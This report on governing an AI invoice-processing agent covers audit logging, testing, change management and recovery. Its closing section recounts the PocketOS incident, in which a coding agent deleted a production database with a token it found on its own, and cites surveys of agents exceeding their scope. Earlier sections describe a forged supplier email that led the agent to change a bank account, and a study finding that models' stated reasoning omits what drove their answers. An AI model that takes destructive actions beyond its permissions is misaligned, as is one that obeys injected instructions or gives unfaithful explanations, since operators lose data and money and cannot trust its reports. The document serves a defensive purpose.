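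Running the model again on the same email helps estimate how often the attack would work. If the model changes the bank account in 60 of 100 new runs, the theft was not a fluke and similar emails will probably succeed. If it never does so in 100 runs, the true rate for that email could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Either result describes the current model, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that handled the original email.

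### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The investigator could also ask the agent why it changed the account. It might answer that the email came from a known supplier and quoted a valid order number. Both reasons sound plausible, but the model generates this answer the same way it generates any other text, and its only record of how it made the earlier choice is whatever text Northmere gives it.

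Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, but it can still omit something that influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a company can't tell whether an explanation is complete just by reading it.

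Cheng and colleagues include such reasoning in the records they recommend for accountability, but they do not test its accuracy. Their sample log shows a better use for it, which is to point investigators to entries they can check. The logged reason for a model's decision to request approval is that the record shows a finished email at 08:24:37. An investigator can look up that entry and confirm it, which would not be possible if the logged reason were only that the email "seemed ready".

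Northmere should therefore store explanations, label them as model output and use them as leads. To test a suspected cause, it can run the model many times with the original input and many times with one part changed. Suppose the forged email contained the sentence "your procurement team has already confirmed this". If the agent changes the account in 60 of 100 runs with that sentence and in five of 100 without it, the sentence probably makes the fraud more likely to succeed, regardless of the agent's explanation.

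### Privacy, access and retention

A log detailed enough for an investigation contains copies of much that the agent has read, including contract prices, bank account details and the names of suppliers' staff. An employee who can't open the contract archive might find the same prices in the agent's log. Holloran warns that a company's monitoring supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's database.

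Northmere can keep its records in two stores. The event log holds identifiers, times, decisions and hashes, and the people who run the agent can search it. A separate store holds the full emails, prompts and outputs, and an investigator needs a recorded reason to open them. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow content to be stored separately and linked from the trace.

Separate storage also makes deletion easier. If the hash chain contains only a hash of each email, Northmere can delete the email and the chain will remain valid. A plain hash of a short value, such as an account number, could still reveal the value after deletion, because someone could hash every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, Northmere should add a random value before hashing, store it with the content and delete both together.

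Nian and colleagues mention redaction, selective recording and hashed summaries as ways to limit what a log reveals, but they don't establish which of these leave enough information for an audit. Removing all account numbers, for example, would have hidden the cause of the €18,400 loss. Logs should never contain passwords or access tokens, since no investigator needs them.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log or read it freely. If Northmere later uses another agent to search the log for problems, that agent will read the stored emails, including any malicious instructions in them, so it should have no tools that can change business records.

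Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each invoice generates 200 kilobytes of text, the total for 250 working days is about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Northmere can keep the logs for every case, and should base its retention period on how long it takes to discover problems and how long it may lawfully hold personal data.

### Log duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Northmere's invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent in its personnel department might be. The duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

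Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these records must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act doesn't specify exactly which data to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to decide that from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

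The article contains one minimum list of what to log, quoted in *Article 12 record keeping*, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's draft notes on the Act, gives much the same list without that limit. A company that followed those notes for a recruitment agent could record all four items and still be unable to explain why the agent rejected someone.

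*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to cover these. But the argument is sound as practical advice, because a deployer would find it hard to monitor human oversight without recording what reviewers saw and decided.

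Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the agent runs on a supplier's platform, the deployer may control very few of the logs, so its contract should guarantee access to them and a way to export them.

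Six months would be too short for Northmere, even where the Act allows it. Internal audit reviews each system only once a year, and in PwC's sales commission example, nobody noticed the overpayments for nine months. Northmere should keep the event log at least until the next annual audit is complete, and longer where accounting or tax law requires it. It can delete the full emails and prompts sooner if it no longer needs them, but should suspend deletion for any case under dispute.

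## Testing the agent and managing changes to it

A log can show Northmere when its agent started misreading credit notes, but the agent may have misread dozens before anyone notices. The cause may be a change nobody at Northmere made, such as a new version of the language model. Change management is the procedure for testing, approving, recording and reversing changes to a system. It usually begins when someone in the company requests a change, so a company with an AI agent also needs a way to catch changes that nobody requested.

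### What can change an agent's behaviour

Six parts affect what the invoice agent does, and outside firms can change most of them. In the table, the model provider is the firm that runs the language model for Northmere. The last column refers to a hash of the agent's definition, a check explained below.

| Part | Example of a change | Can an outside firm make it without asking? | Would the hash reveal it? |
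|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the version behind a general name | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version | No, if the name stays the same |
| Prompt | Someone adds a line about deposit invoices | Only if the prompt belongs to a purchased agent | Yes, if Northmere holds the prompt |
| Tools | The contract search returns three results instead of ten | Yes, if an outside firm runs the tool | Only if the tool's definition changes too |
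| Connected data | A supplier adopts a new invoice layout | Yes | No |
| Policies | The payment tolerance rises from 2% to 3% | No, if Northmere runs the policy engine | Only if the definition includes the rules |
| Business systems | An update renames a field in the finance system | Yes, if the vendor hosts the system | No |

Changes in connected data are the easiest to overlook because people rarely think of a supplier's invoice as a software change. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI process estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed. The team found the gap only in its month-end analysis.

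### When the model provider makes the change

If the provider allows it, Northmere can pin the model by requesting an exact version instead of a general name that points to the newest one. Even then, the provider may change the server software or the safety filters that screen requests, and it will probably withdraw the version one day. If Northmere buys a complete agent, the vendor may also control the prompt and tools.

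COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before such a change affects their work, and says they may need to require the vendor to notify them. Northmere's contract should therefore set a notice period and a period when both the old and new versions are available. Northmere needs that overlap to compare the two versions and to return to the old one if necessary.

Northmere can look for unannounced changes by running the same 200 past invoices through the agent every night. If the agent usually gets four wrong, ten or more errors would occur by chance on fewer than 1% of nights, so someone should investigate a result that high before the morning's invoices arrive. The nightly test adds a fifth to the model's workload, and a small decline, from four errors to six, could still go unnoticed for a couple of weeks.

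Frequent testing matters as much as a quick response. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a vendor updated the text-recognition software behind a tool that extracts contract clauses, and the tool's accuracy fell. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the legal team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. But a fault that starts just after a quarterly check could go undetected for almost three months, while Northmere processed about 60,000 invoices.

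### Version records and the hash of an agent's definition

COSO recommends that companies control prompts, data connections and transformation rules like other system settings, with a version history, approvals and a plan for reversing changes. For important processes, it also calls for an AI "bill of materials", which lists items such as the model version, its settings and any plugins.

Northmere should number each combination of parts as one release, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with the next. Release 14, for example, could consist of a pinned model, prompt 31, a temperature of zero, the tool definitions, version 22 of the policy rules and the code for the fixed steps. To go back to release 13, staff would restore all its parts together.

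A hash, the same kind of short code that protects a log, can confirm that the agent in use matches the recorded release. Kaptein and colleagues propose calculating a hash of the agent's definition when a company registers the agent. The policy engine recalculates it at the start of every task and rejects the agent if the two hashes differ. Each approved change requires a new registration, which produces a new hash and retires the old one. The check is meant to catch agents that have modified themselves, but it would also catch unapproved edits to the prompt by an employee.

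The hash covers only what is in the definition. If the definition contains a general model name, the hash stays the same when the provider replaces the model behind that name. Northmere can detect more changes by including the exact model version, the policy rules and its own tool code. It can't hash a provider's model because it doesn't have the file, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can hash that model.

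The hash check at the start of a task can also miss later changes, since an agent that can write and run code might alter itself afterwards. When the hash changes, someone still has to find out why, because correcting a comma and deleting a safety instruction both produce a new hash.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a new release handles 300 test invoices without an error. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the invoices are independent, the chance of a clean test of $n$ invoices is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

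$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Test invoices, all correct | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty invoices a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

After 300 clean invoices, Northmere still can't rule out ten faulty ones a day. The agent may be much better than that, but showing it would take a larger test. One error in $n$ test invoices raises the upper bound on the error rate to about $4.7/n$, and two errors raise it to about $6.3/n$.

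Northmere should fix the number of test cases in advance and count every test. An agent that makes an error on 1% of invoices has only a 5% chance of processing 300 of them without an error. If a team repeats the test ten times with new invoices and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting an error-free test rises to about 40%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Running 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 results. These help measure pass^k, the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will handle other invoices.

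Even 300 different invoices may contain less information than they seem to, if ten come from each of 30 suppliers and the agent tends to fail on a whole layout. A common correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of invoices per supplier and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 invoices are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. A test without errors can't reveal $\rho$, so Northmere should include as many suppliers as possible.

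The agent's failure rate on some types of case can also be higher than the overall bound. If one invoice in ten is a bad scan, a random sample of 300 will include about 30. Even if the agent handles all of those correctly, its failure rate on bad scans could still be almost 10%. If two emails a day ask for a change of bank account, there is a 55% chance that the test won't include any. Northmere should test such cases separately and use more of them than a random sample would include.

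### Taking a new model through its stages

If the model provider were going to withdraw Northmere's pinned version in three months, Northmere could move to the next version as follows. The numbers are examples, and a company should base its own on how much loss it can accept.

| Stage | What Northmere does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Runs both versions on 1,000 past invoices | The new version makes no more errors than the old one, and staff have resolved any new errors that could recur |
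| 2. Trial without write access | The new version reads 3,000 live invoices while the old one does the work | Staff find no error that would have passed the checks and led to a wrong payment |
| 3. Limited release | The new version handles 50 random invoices a day for ten days | All 500 leave correct records in every system |
| 4. Comparison | Each version handles a random half of two days' invoices | At 95% confidence, the new error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points higher |
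| 5. Full release | The new version handles every invoice | Checks and clerks find errors in fewer than 35 invoices on each day of the first month |
| 6. Reversal | Staff switch back to the old version, first as a rehearsal before stage 5 | The old version is working within 15 minutes and gives its usual results on 20 test invoices |

In the replay, both versions read the same invoices, so the comparison rests on the invoices that only one version gets right. If the old version gets 20 invoices wrong, the new one gets 12 wrong, and nine of those errors are shared, the new version corrects 11 errors and adds three. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 3% of the time. Northmere still has to check the three new errors, because if they all come from one large supplier, the release could cause a wrong payment every week.

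The replay should include cases that should be refused. Sure recommends testing scenarios such as missing approvals, unauthorized requests and attempts to misuse tools, then repeating a refused case after the missing condition is met. For example, Northmere can test a change of bank account without procurement's approval, which should fail, and then the same change with approval, which should succeed. Without the second test, a system that blocked every change would get a perfect score. The forged €18,400 email should stay in this set permanently.

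For the trial, Northmere should remove the new version's write permissions in the business systems. Clerks can then check every invoice on which the two versions disagree. They also need to check a random sample of the others, because both versions may make the same mistake.

The limited release is needed because a trial of this kind can't show what happens after the new version changes a record. Each step in the trial starts from records the old version left. Northmere should choose its 50 invoices at random, because small, simple invoices would reveal little about the rest. To limit the risk, clerks can spend about two and a half hours checking all 50 before the treasurer's afternoon release.

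The comparison needs a large sample. If each version makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices, the new version's true error rate could still be up to about one percentage point higher, at 95% confidence, which would mean ten more errors a day. Reducing that margin to half a point would take more than 4,000 invoices for each version.

Small declines can also add up. If five releases in a row each pass the comparison with the previous release but raise the error rate by one percentage point, the rate rises from 2% to 7%. Northmere should therefore also compare each release with a fixed original standard. COSO warns of a similar problem, "threshold creep", in which a company gradually lets more transactions through automatically.

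During full release, a limit of 35 errors a day leaves room for ordinary variation. If errors occur independently at the usual rate of 20 a day, a day with 35 or more would occur by chance about once every two or three years. If the rate doubled to 40, errors would have about an 80% chance of reaching the limit on the first day. When the limit is reached, Northmere should switch back before looking for the cause. About 25 more invoices arrive in 15 minutes. Switching back restores the old agent but doesn't correct any records the new one has changed.

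The person who wrote the change shouldn't approve its release. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its output. In its example of automatic reconciliations, any change to the posting threshold needs several approvals and a sample check afterwards. A small correction to a prompt can skip weeks of trials but should still go through the replay, because even a small change in wording can alter the output.

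### When test cases don't represent live ones

These calculations assume that live invoices resemble the test cases. In COSO's example of the clause extractor, accuracy was high on clean PDFs but fell sharply on scanned faxes. In another, a procurement tool misread a supplier's discount terms as "no discount" because the supplier's new template worded them unusually. The team began to flag new templates automatically. Northmere could similarly send the first few invoices in any new layout to a clerk.

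The answers in a test set can also be wrong. If Northmere treats whatever the old agent did as correct, a new version that fixes one of the old agent's mistakes will appear to have made an error. A clerk should check the answers against the original documents. The team also shouldn't report results on the same cases it used to adjust the prompt. Northmere can prevent this by hiding some cases from the developers until the final test.

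A test set drawn from August's invoices may also contain few of the credits and corrections that arrive at the end of the year. Northmere should add recent cases every month but keep a fixed core of cases, so that it can compare results over time.

The $3/n$ bound is of little use against fraud. It holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases, but a fraudster will look for a message that works.

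### How auditors test automated and manual controls

An outside auditor may also have to decide whether Northmere's controls worked. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers audits of US public companies' internal control over financial reporting, the process meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. It would apply to Northmere only if Northmere were a US public company, but the reasoning is useful elsewhere.

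The standard distinguishes between a control with a faulty design and one that doesn't operate as designed. In the €18,400 theft, the finance system correctly compared the payment with the supplier's record, but the control's design was faulty because the agent could change that record. The auditor also has to test a control directly, because a year without a known wrong payment doesn't prove that the control works.

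An auditor usually tests a manual control, such as a clerk's check of an invoice, on a sample, because people get tired and make mistakes. Fully automated controls generally don't fail this way, so the PCAOB allows a method called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years the auditor can rely on that result without repeating the test, provided the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are still effective and continue to be tested. The auditor must also verify that the control itself hasn't changed.

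With benchmarking, the auditor still has to establish a new baseline after a time that depends on the circumstances. A control may also rely on data that has changed, such as a table of interest rates, or on an assumption that no longer holds. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops working when negative amounts appear. Northmere's 2% rule has this weakness, because an invoice for minus €500 is always below the limit.

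### Why an agent fits neither method

PCAOB lists three factors that help an auditor decide whether benchmarking is suitable. Northmere's payment rule does well on all of them, but the model's reading of invoices does not:

| Factor in AS 2201 | Payment rule in code | Model's reading of an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor match the control to a defined program? | Yes | Only partly, because the result also depends on the model, the prompt and the email |
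| Is it stable? | Yes, between approved changes | Only while every part stays fixed |
| Is there a reliable record of when programs went live? | Yes, if Northmere keeps one | For Northmere's code, but perhaps not for the provider's model |

The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when a program change is unlikely, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Northmere can't modify a rented model either, but the provider can. Even an unchanged model may give different results for the same invoice, so a single baseline test is weaker evidence for a model than for a rule in code.

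Sampling the agent's work like a clerk's can leave more errors undetected, because the agent handles many more invoices. If an auditor checks 25 invoices from either one and finds no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%. At that rate, the agent at Northmere would produce roughly 110 faulty invoices a day, while a clerk who handles 50 invoices a day would produce about six.

A model update weakens the sample further. If the provider replaces the model in July and 13 of the 25 invoices date from before the change, the auditor has only 12 cases for the new version, and the upper bound on its error rate is 22%. The PCAOB also requires evidence that controls have worked for a sufficient period before the date of the auditor's opinion, so Northmere should avoid changing models in the last weeks of its financial year.

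It is sensible to test each part with a method that suits it. The auditor can benchmark the payment rule and sample procurement's phone calls as a manual control. Northmere can provide a much larger test of how the model reads invoices, such as 3,000 cases for each release, and the auditor can independently check some of the answers. The parts still depend on one another. If the model misreads an invoice total, the payment rule will compare the wrong number with the order, even though the rule itself is working correctly.

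The amount of evidence also depends on how much the company relies on the model. COSO says a company relies on AI if it uses the output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. For example, a manager relies on AI when approving a match between two records after seeing only the AI's output, but not when repeating the match for every item or a sample. COSO asks companies that rely on AI to document the prompt, settings and model version, justify their sampling and record how they resolved exceptions.

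An error rate that troubles Northmere's suppliers may not be serious for its accounts. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time. Even if the agent makes many small errors, a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements might catch wrong payments before they distort the accounts.

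The model provider's controls may matter too. If an outside firm's services are part of the information system used to prepare the accounts, the auditor has to consider that firm's work. The auditor needs evidence that the firm's controls worked, which could be a report that includes tests of them or other evidence, such as the company's own checks of selected results. A report that only describes the controls isn't enough. PCAOB wrote these requirements for service organizations in general, so Northmere should ask whether a provider's report covers model updates or only matters such as data security.

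### What standard setters and audit firms have said

US regulators began with general reminders. In December, McGowan (2025) reported in *Audit Insider*, a newsletter from the Center for Audit Quality, that staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had stressed governance of AI at a major accounting conference. Auditors there heard that they need to understand and document a model's design and maintain human oversight in AI-driven controls. Documenting the design is harder with a rented model, since the provider may disclose little about it.

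COSO published its guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) points out that such guidance supports COSO's formal framework but doesn't have the same authority. Following the guidance is good evidence of care, but an auditor can still find that a particular control doesn't work.

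COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change, because the output of generative AI varies. A company could set tolerances for accuracy, data leaks, bias and other measures instead of using a single pass or fail. Tolerances make sense for reading invoices, where Northmere already expects some errors. They would be a bad way to judge whether the agent can change a bank account without approval, because code can block that every time. A good accuracy score also shouldn't make up for a security failure.

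The large audit firms broadly favour more continuous testing. PwC's Acciarri and Sullivan recommend larger samples, constant monitoring and fixed limits on acceptable variation. They would also extend the company's assessment under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law behind these audits, to the software that coordinates agents across systems. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) calls for testing unusual cases, comparing output with results known to be correct, and using circuit-breakers, which stop an agent when something looks wrong.

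Another KPMG article, *AI's transformative role in financial reporting*, predicts that companies will gradually move from heavy reliance on human review to more automated controls as confidence in the models grows. That is plausible given how often reviewers miss errors, but the confidence should come from test results for the release in use, which are stronger evidence than a good record with last year's model.

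Only some AI tools need this treatment. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), from the consulting firm Uniqus, would apply it to an agent that supports a financial control, initiates or records a transaction, or changes important reference data, among other conditions. Northmere's agent qualifies because its readings determine which payments the code proposes. An agent that only drafts replies to job applicants probably wouldn't qualify.

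The PCAOB has yet to explain how its standards apply to agents. In May 2026 it planned to research whether the growing use of technology by auditors and companies required action, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). By November, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed planned staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects its audit, but the staff had not issued it. Until they do, a company should agree with its auditor before the financial year begins on what to test and what evidence to keep, because nobody can test a model in December if its provider withdrew it in July.

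## Stopping an agent and repairing its mistakes

Northmere can return to an earlier release of its agent in 15 minutes, but this does not undo the changes the faulty release made to records. Repairing those records may take far longer than stopping the agent. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small software company, found that one mistaken tool call had deleted both its customers' records and the backups it expected to restore them from.

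### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of its software. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

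1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. The agent used the token to send Railway one request, `volumeDelete`. Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, asked for no confirmation. The volume held the live database.
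5. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses couldn't find their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and began to rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

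### Three accounts of the deletion

Crane wrote his long post before the recovery, so it is a better source for the disruption than for the final loss. He also says every Railway token has unlimited access. Railway's Abdelwahab contradicts this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which describes tokens that cover only one workspace or project. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious that users could choose a scope, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

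Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the backups, but according to Abdelwahab, it made them look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copies Railway used for the recovery.

The third account came from the agent. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had broken every principle it was given. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, although Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* notes that this one reads like a confession.

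The agent's answer is still useful for the rule it quoted, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of program code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what happened. Even a better-worded instruction couldn't have blocked the request.

### What Railway changed and how the parties divided the blame

Before the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

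Railway had documented the difference. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for data from before the evening of 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back, but a company can't rely on such a recovery.

| Party | Its part in the loss | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said nothing had warned PocketOS what the token could do |
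| Cursor | Its agent took a destructive action without approval, although Cursor advertises safeguards against this | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
| Anthropic | Its model chose the deletion | Live Science had asked for comment and was waiting; Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility |
| Railway | Its API deleted live data at once, and its design made an overly broad token easy to create | Recovered the data, changed the API and partly admitted fault |

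The agent's choice started the incident, but a faulty script or a thief with the same token could have sent the same request. Railway's delay protects customers in all three cases, while a better model or prompt would only make the agent less likely to send such a request. Who owes compensation is a separate legal question.

### What incident collections can show

PocketOS is one of many published cases. In *I broke something*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports a later case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

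Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, assembled one of the larger collections of cases for Cyera, which sells data security products. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online threads about software failures. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned the records, picked out relevant cases and grouped them, and the researchers then reviewed the results. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

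The largest group of failures in the collection is 65 cases of deleted data or code. Another 23 are silent failures, such as invented records that passed as real ones. In one financial case, a programming agent kept retrying a request and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was in place to stop it. The category totals should be treated with some caution because they add up to 218 rather than 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

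This evidence doesn't give a failure rate. Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives 2.6%, but that is a share of incident records. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of tasks agents carried out, which nobody has counted. A deleted database also attracts far more attention than a wrong payment term. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. The rise could reflect more agents, more serious errors or more reporting.

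Incident collections can also preserve early mistakes. A month after Railway recovered PocketOS's data, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also reports "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database lists the same case as *Incident 1469*, so adding the three collections together would count it three times.

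Surveys have a different weakness. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported agents that exceeded their intended scope. The figure doesn't show how often this happened, because a company with one such event counts the same as a company with one every day. The survey was also commissioned by Zenity, a security vendor.

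### Why business systems have no common undo

Within one database, software can group several changes into a transaction. If the last change fails, the database cancels the others. Northmere's supplier, finance and ticketing systems are separate products with no shared transaction, so when the finance system rejects a payment, the supplier system keeps the change it accepted two seconds earlier.

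Each step therefore needs a compensating action, a new action that reverses or offsets the effect of an earlier one:

| Completed step | Compensating action | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the invoice to an order | Release the match | Another invoice that someone rejected because the order looked taken |
| Changed the supplier record | Restore the earlier value | Payments that have already used the wrong value |
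| Proposed a payment | Cancel the proposal before its release | Money already sent, which Northmere can only ask the recipient or the bank to return |
| Closed the ticket | Reopen it and tell the supplier | The delay |

Compensation usually undoes steps in reverse order. If Northmere restored a bank account before cancelling the payment proposal, the treasurer might release the payment in between, and it could go to whichever account the proposal had copied.

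A compensating action also must not overwrite someone else's work. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a supplier's telephone number in the morning and procurement enters the correct one at noon. Restoring the old number in the afternoon would erase procurement's correction. The code should restore the old number only if the field still contains the value the agent entered, and otherwise send the case to a person.

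Northmere should write and test these actions before the agent goes live, and run them as fixed code. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. Railway offers no measurements, but the PocketOS deletion was an attempted repair.

### How a key prevents a second payment

When the finance system doesn't answer a request, the payment code can't determine whether the request never arrived or the finance system created the proposal and the reply got lost. If 10 of Northmere's 1,000 daily requests go unanswered and 5 of them created a proposal, repeating all 10 would create 5 duplicates, and repeating none would leave 5 suppliers unpaid.

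An idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request, solves this problem by letting the receiving system recognise a repeat. The finance system stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the system returns that result instead of creating another proposal.

The details matter:

- Fixed code should build the key from the task identifier and the step, so that every attempt carries the same key.
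- The finance system has to save the key and create the proposal in one transaction. Otherwise a crash between the two could still allow a duplicate.
- If a known key arrives with a different amount or supplier, the system should reject the request.
- The system must keep each key for longer than any retry could last, including one that waits over a weekend.

An older finance system may not support such keys. The payment code could search for an existing proposal before trying again, but two copies of the code might search at the same moment and both find nothing. A safer option is a rule in the finance database that allows only one payment for each combination of supplier and invoice number.

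### An invoice whose payment step failed

Suppose a supplier sends Northmere an invoice for €7,300. Code matches the invoice to the order and enters 2 December as the date of the supplier's last invoice. It then sends the finance system a request to create the payment proposal and gets no reply for 30 seconds.

The supplier record now suggests that Northmere has dealt with the invoice, although there may be no payment. If staff simply restarted the task, a check for duplicates might find the date and reject the invoice, and the supplier would never get its money. The code should handle the failure like this:

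1. It marks the payment as "unknown" and leaves the ticket open.
2. It asks the finance system whether a proposal with the key `inv-121350-pay` exists.
3. If one exists, the code saves its number and closes the ticket. Nothing needs repair.
4. If none exists, the code repeats the request with the same key. Should the first request turn up late, the finance system will recognise it as a repeat.
5. If the finance system refuses the payment, for example because the buyer has cancelled the order, the code restores the earlier invoice date, provided the field still contains 2 December from this task. It then releases the order match and sends the invoice to a clerk.
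6. The code logs every repair under the original task identifier and leaves the earlier entries in place, so an auditor can see both the error and the correction.

The supplier is owed the money, so finishing the task is better than reversing it, and compensation is the fallback here. Some changes should stay even when the payment fails. For example, if procurement had confirmed the supplier's new bank account that morning, restoring the old one would send the next payment to the wrong account.

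A repair can also fail. If the supplier system is down at step 5, the code should retry with a separate key for the repair and alert a clerk after an hour.

### What daily reconciliation finds

Some failures leave no error message. Reconciliation means comparing records that should agree and explaining every difference. Northmere already searches each day for invoices that have no payment proposal, hold or open question. It should extend that search to every pair of systems the agent affects:

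| Comparison | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Invoice emails with payment proposals | A missing or duplicate payment |
| Changed bank accounts with procurement's approvals | A change that nobody confirmed |
| Released payments with the bank statement | A payment that failed, or one the finance system doesn't know about |
| Closed tickets with proposals and refusals | A ticket the agent closed too early |

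The first two comparisons should run before the treasurer's afternoon release, while Northmere can still cancel a payment. The code has to match invoices to proposals one by one, because comparing totals can hide errors. If the agent skips one invoice and pays another twice, 1,000 invoices still produce 1,000 proposals.

Reconciliation can't detect an error when both records contain the same false value, as the payment and the supplier record did in the €18,400 theft. Comparing them with procurement's approvals would have revealed the missing confirmation. When an error has spread through all of Northmere's own systems, the company needs outside evidence to detect it, such as a supplier's monthly statement.

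### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Compensating actions can't restore a record that no longer exists. With delayed deletion, a system hides a record and erases it only after a fixed period. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, where the founder noticed the loss almost at once. At a company that closes for the weekend, a deletion on Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, so a week would be safer.

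The delay has to apply to every way of deleting data. PocketOS's agent used Railway's API, which lacked the protection that the dashboard offered. Northmere can test this by deleting a dummy supplier record with the agent's credentials and then trying to recover it. Those credentials shouldn't let the agent shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin.

Backups need to be out of the agent's reach too, preferably in a different account with different credentials. Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database separately to guard against this. A backup also lacks any work done after it was made. If Northmere copies its finance database every midnight and loses the database at 4 p.m., it has to rebuild 16 hours of work.

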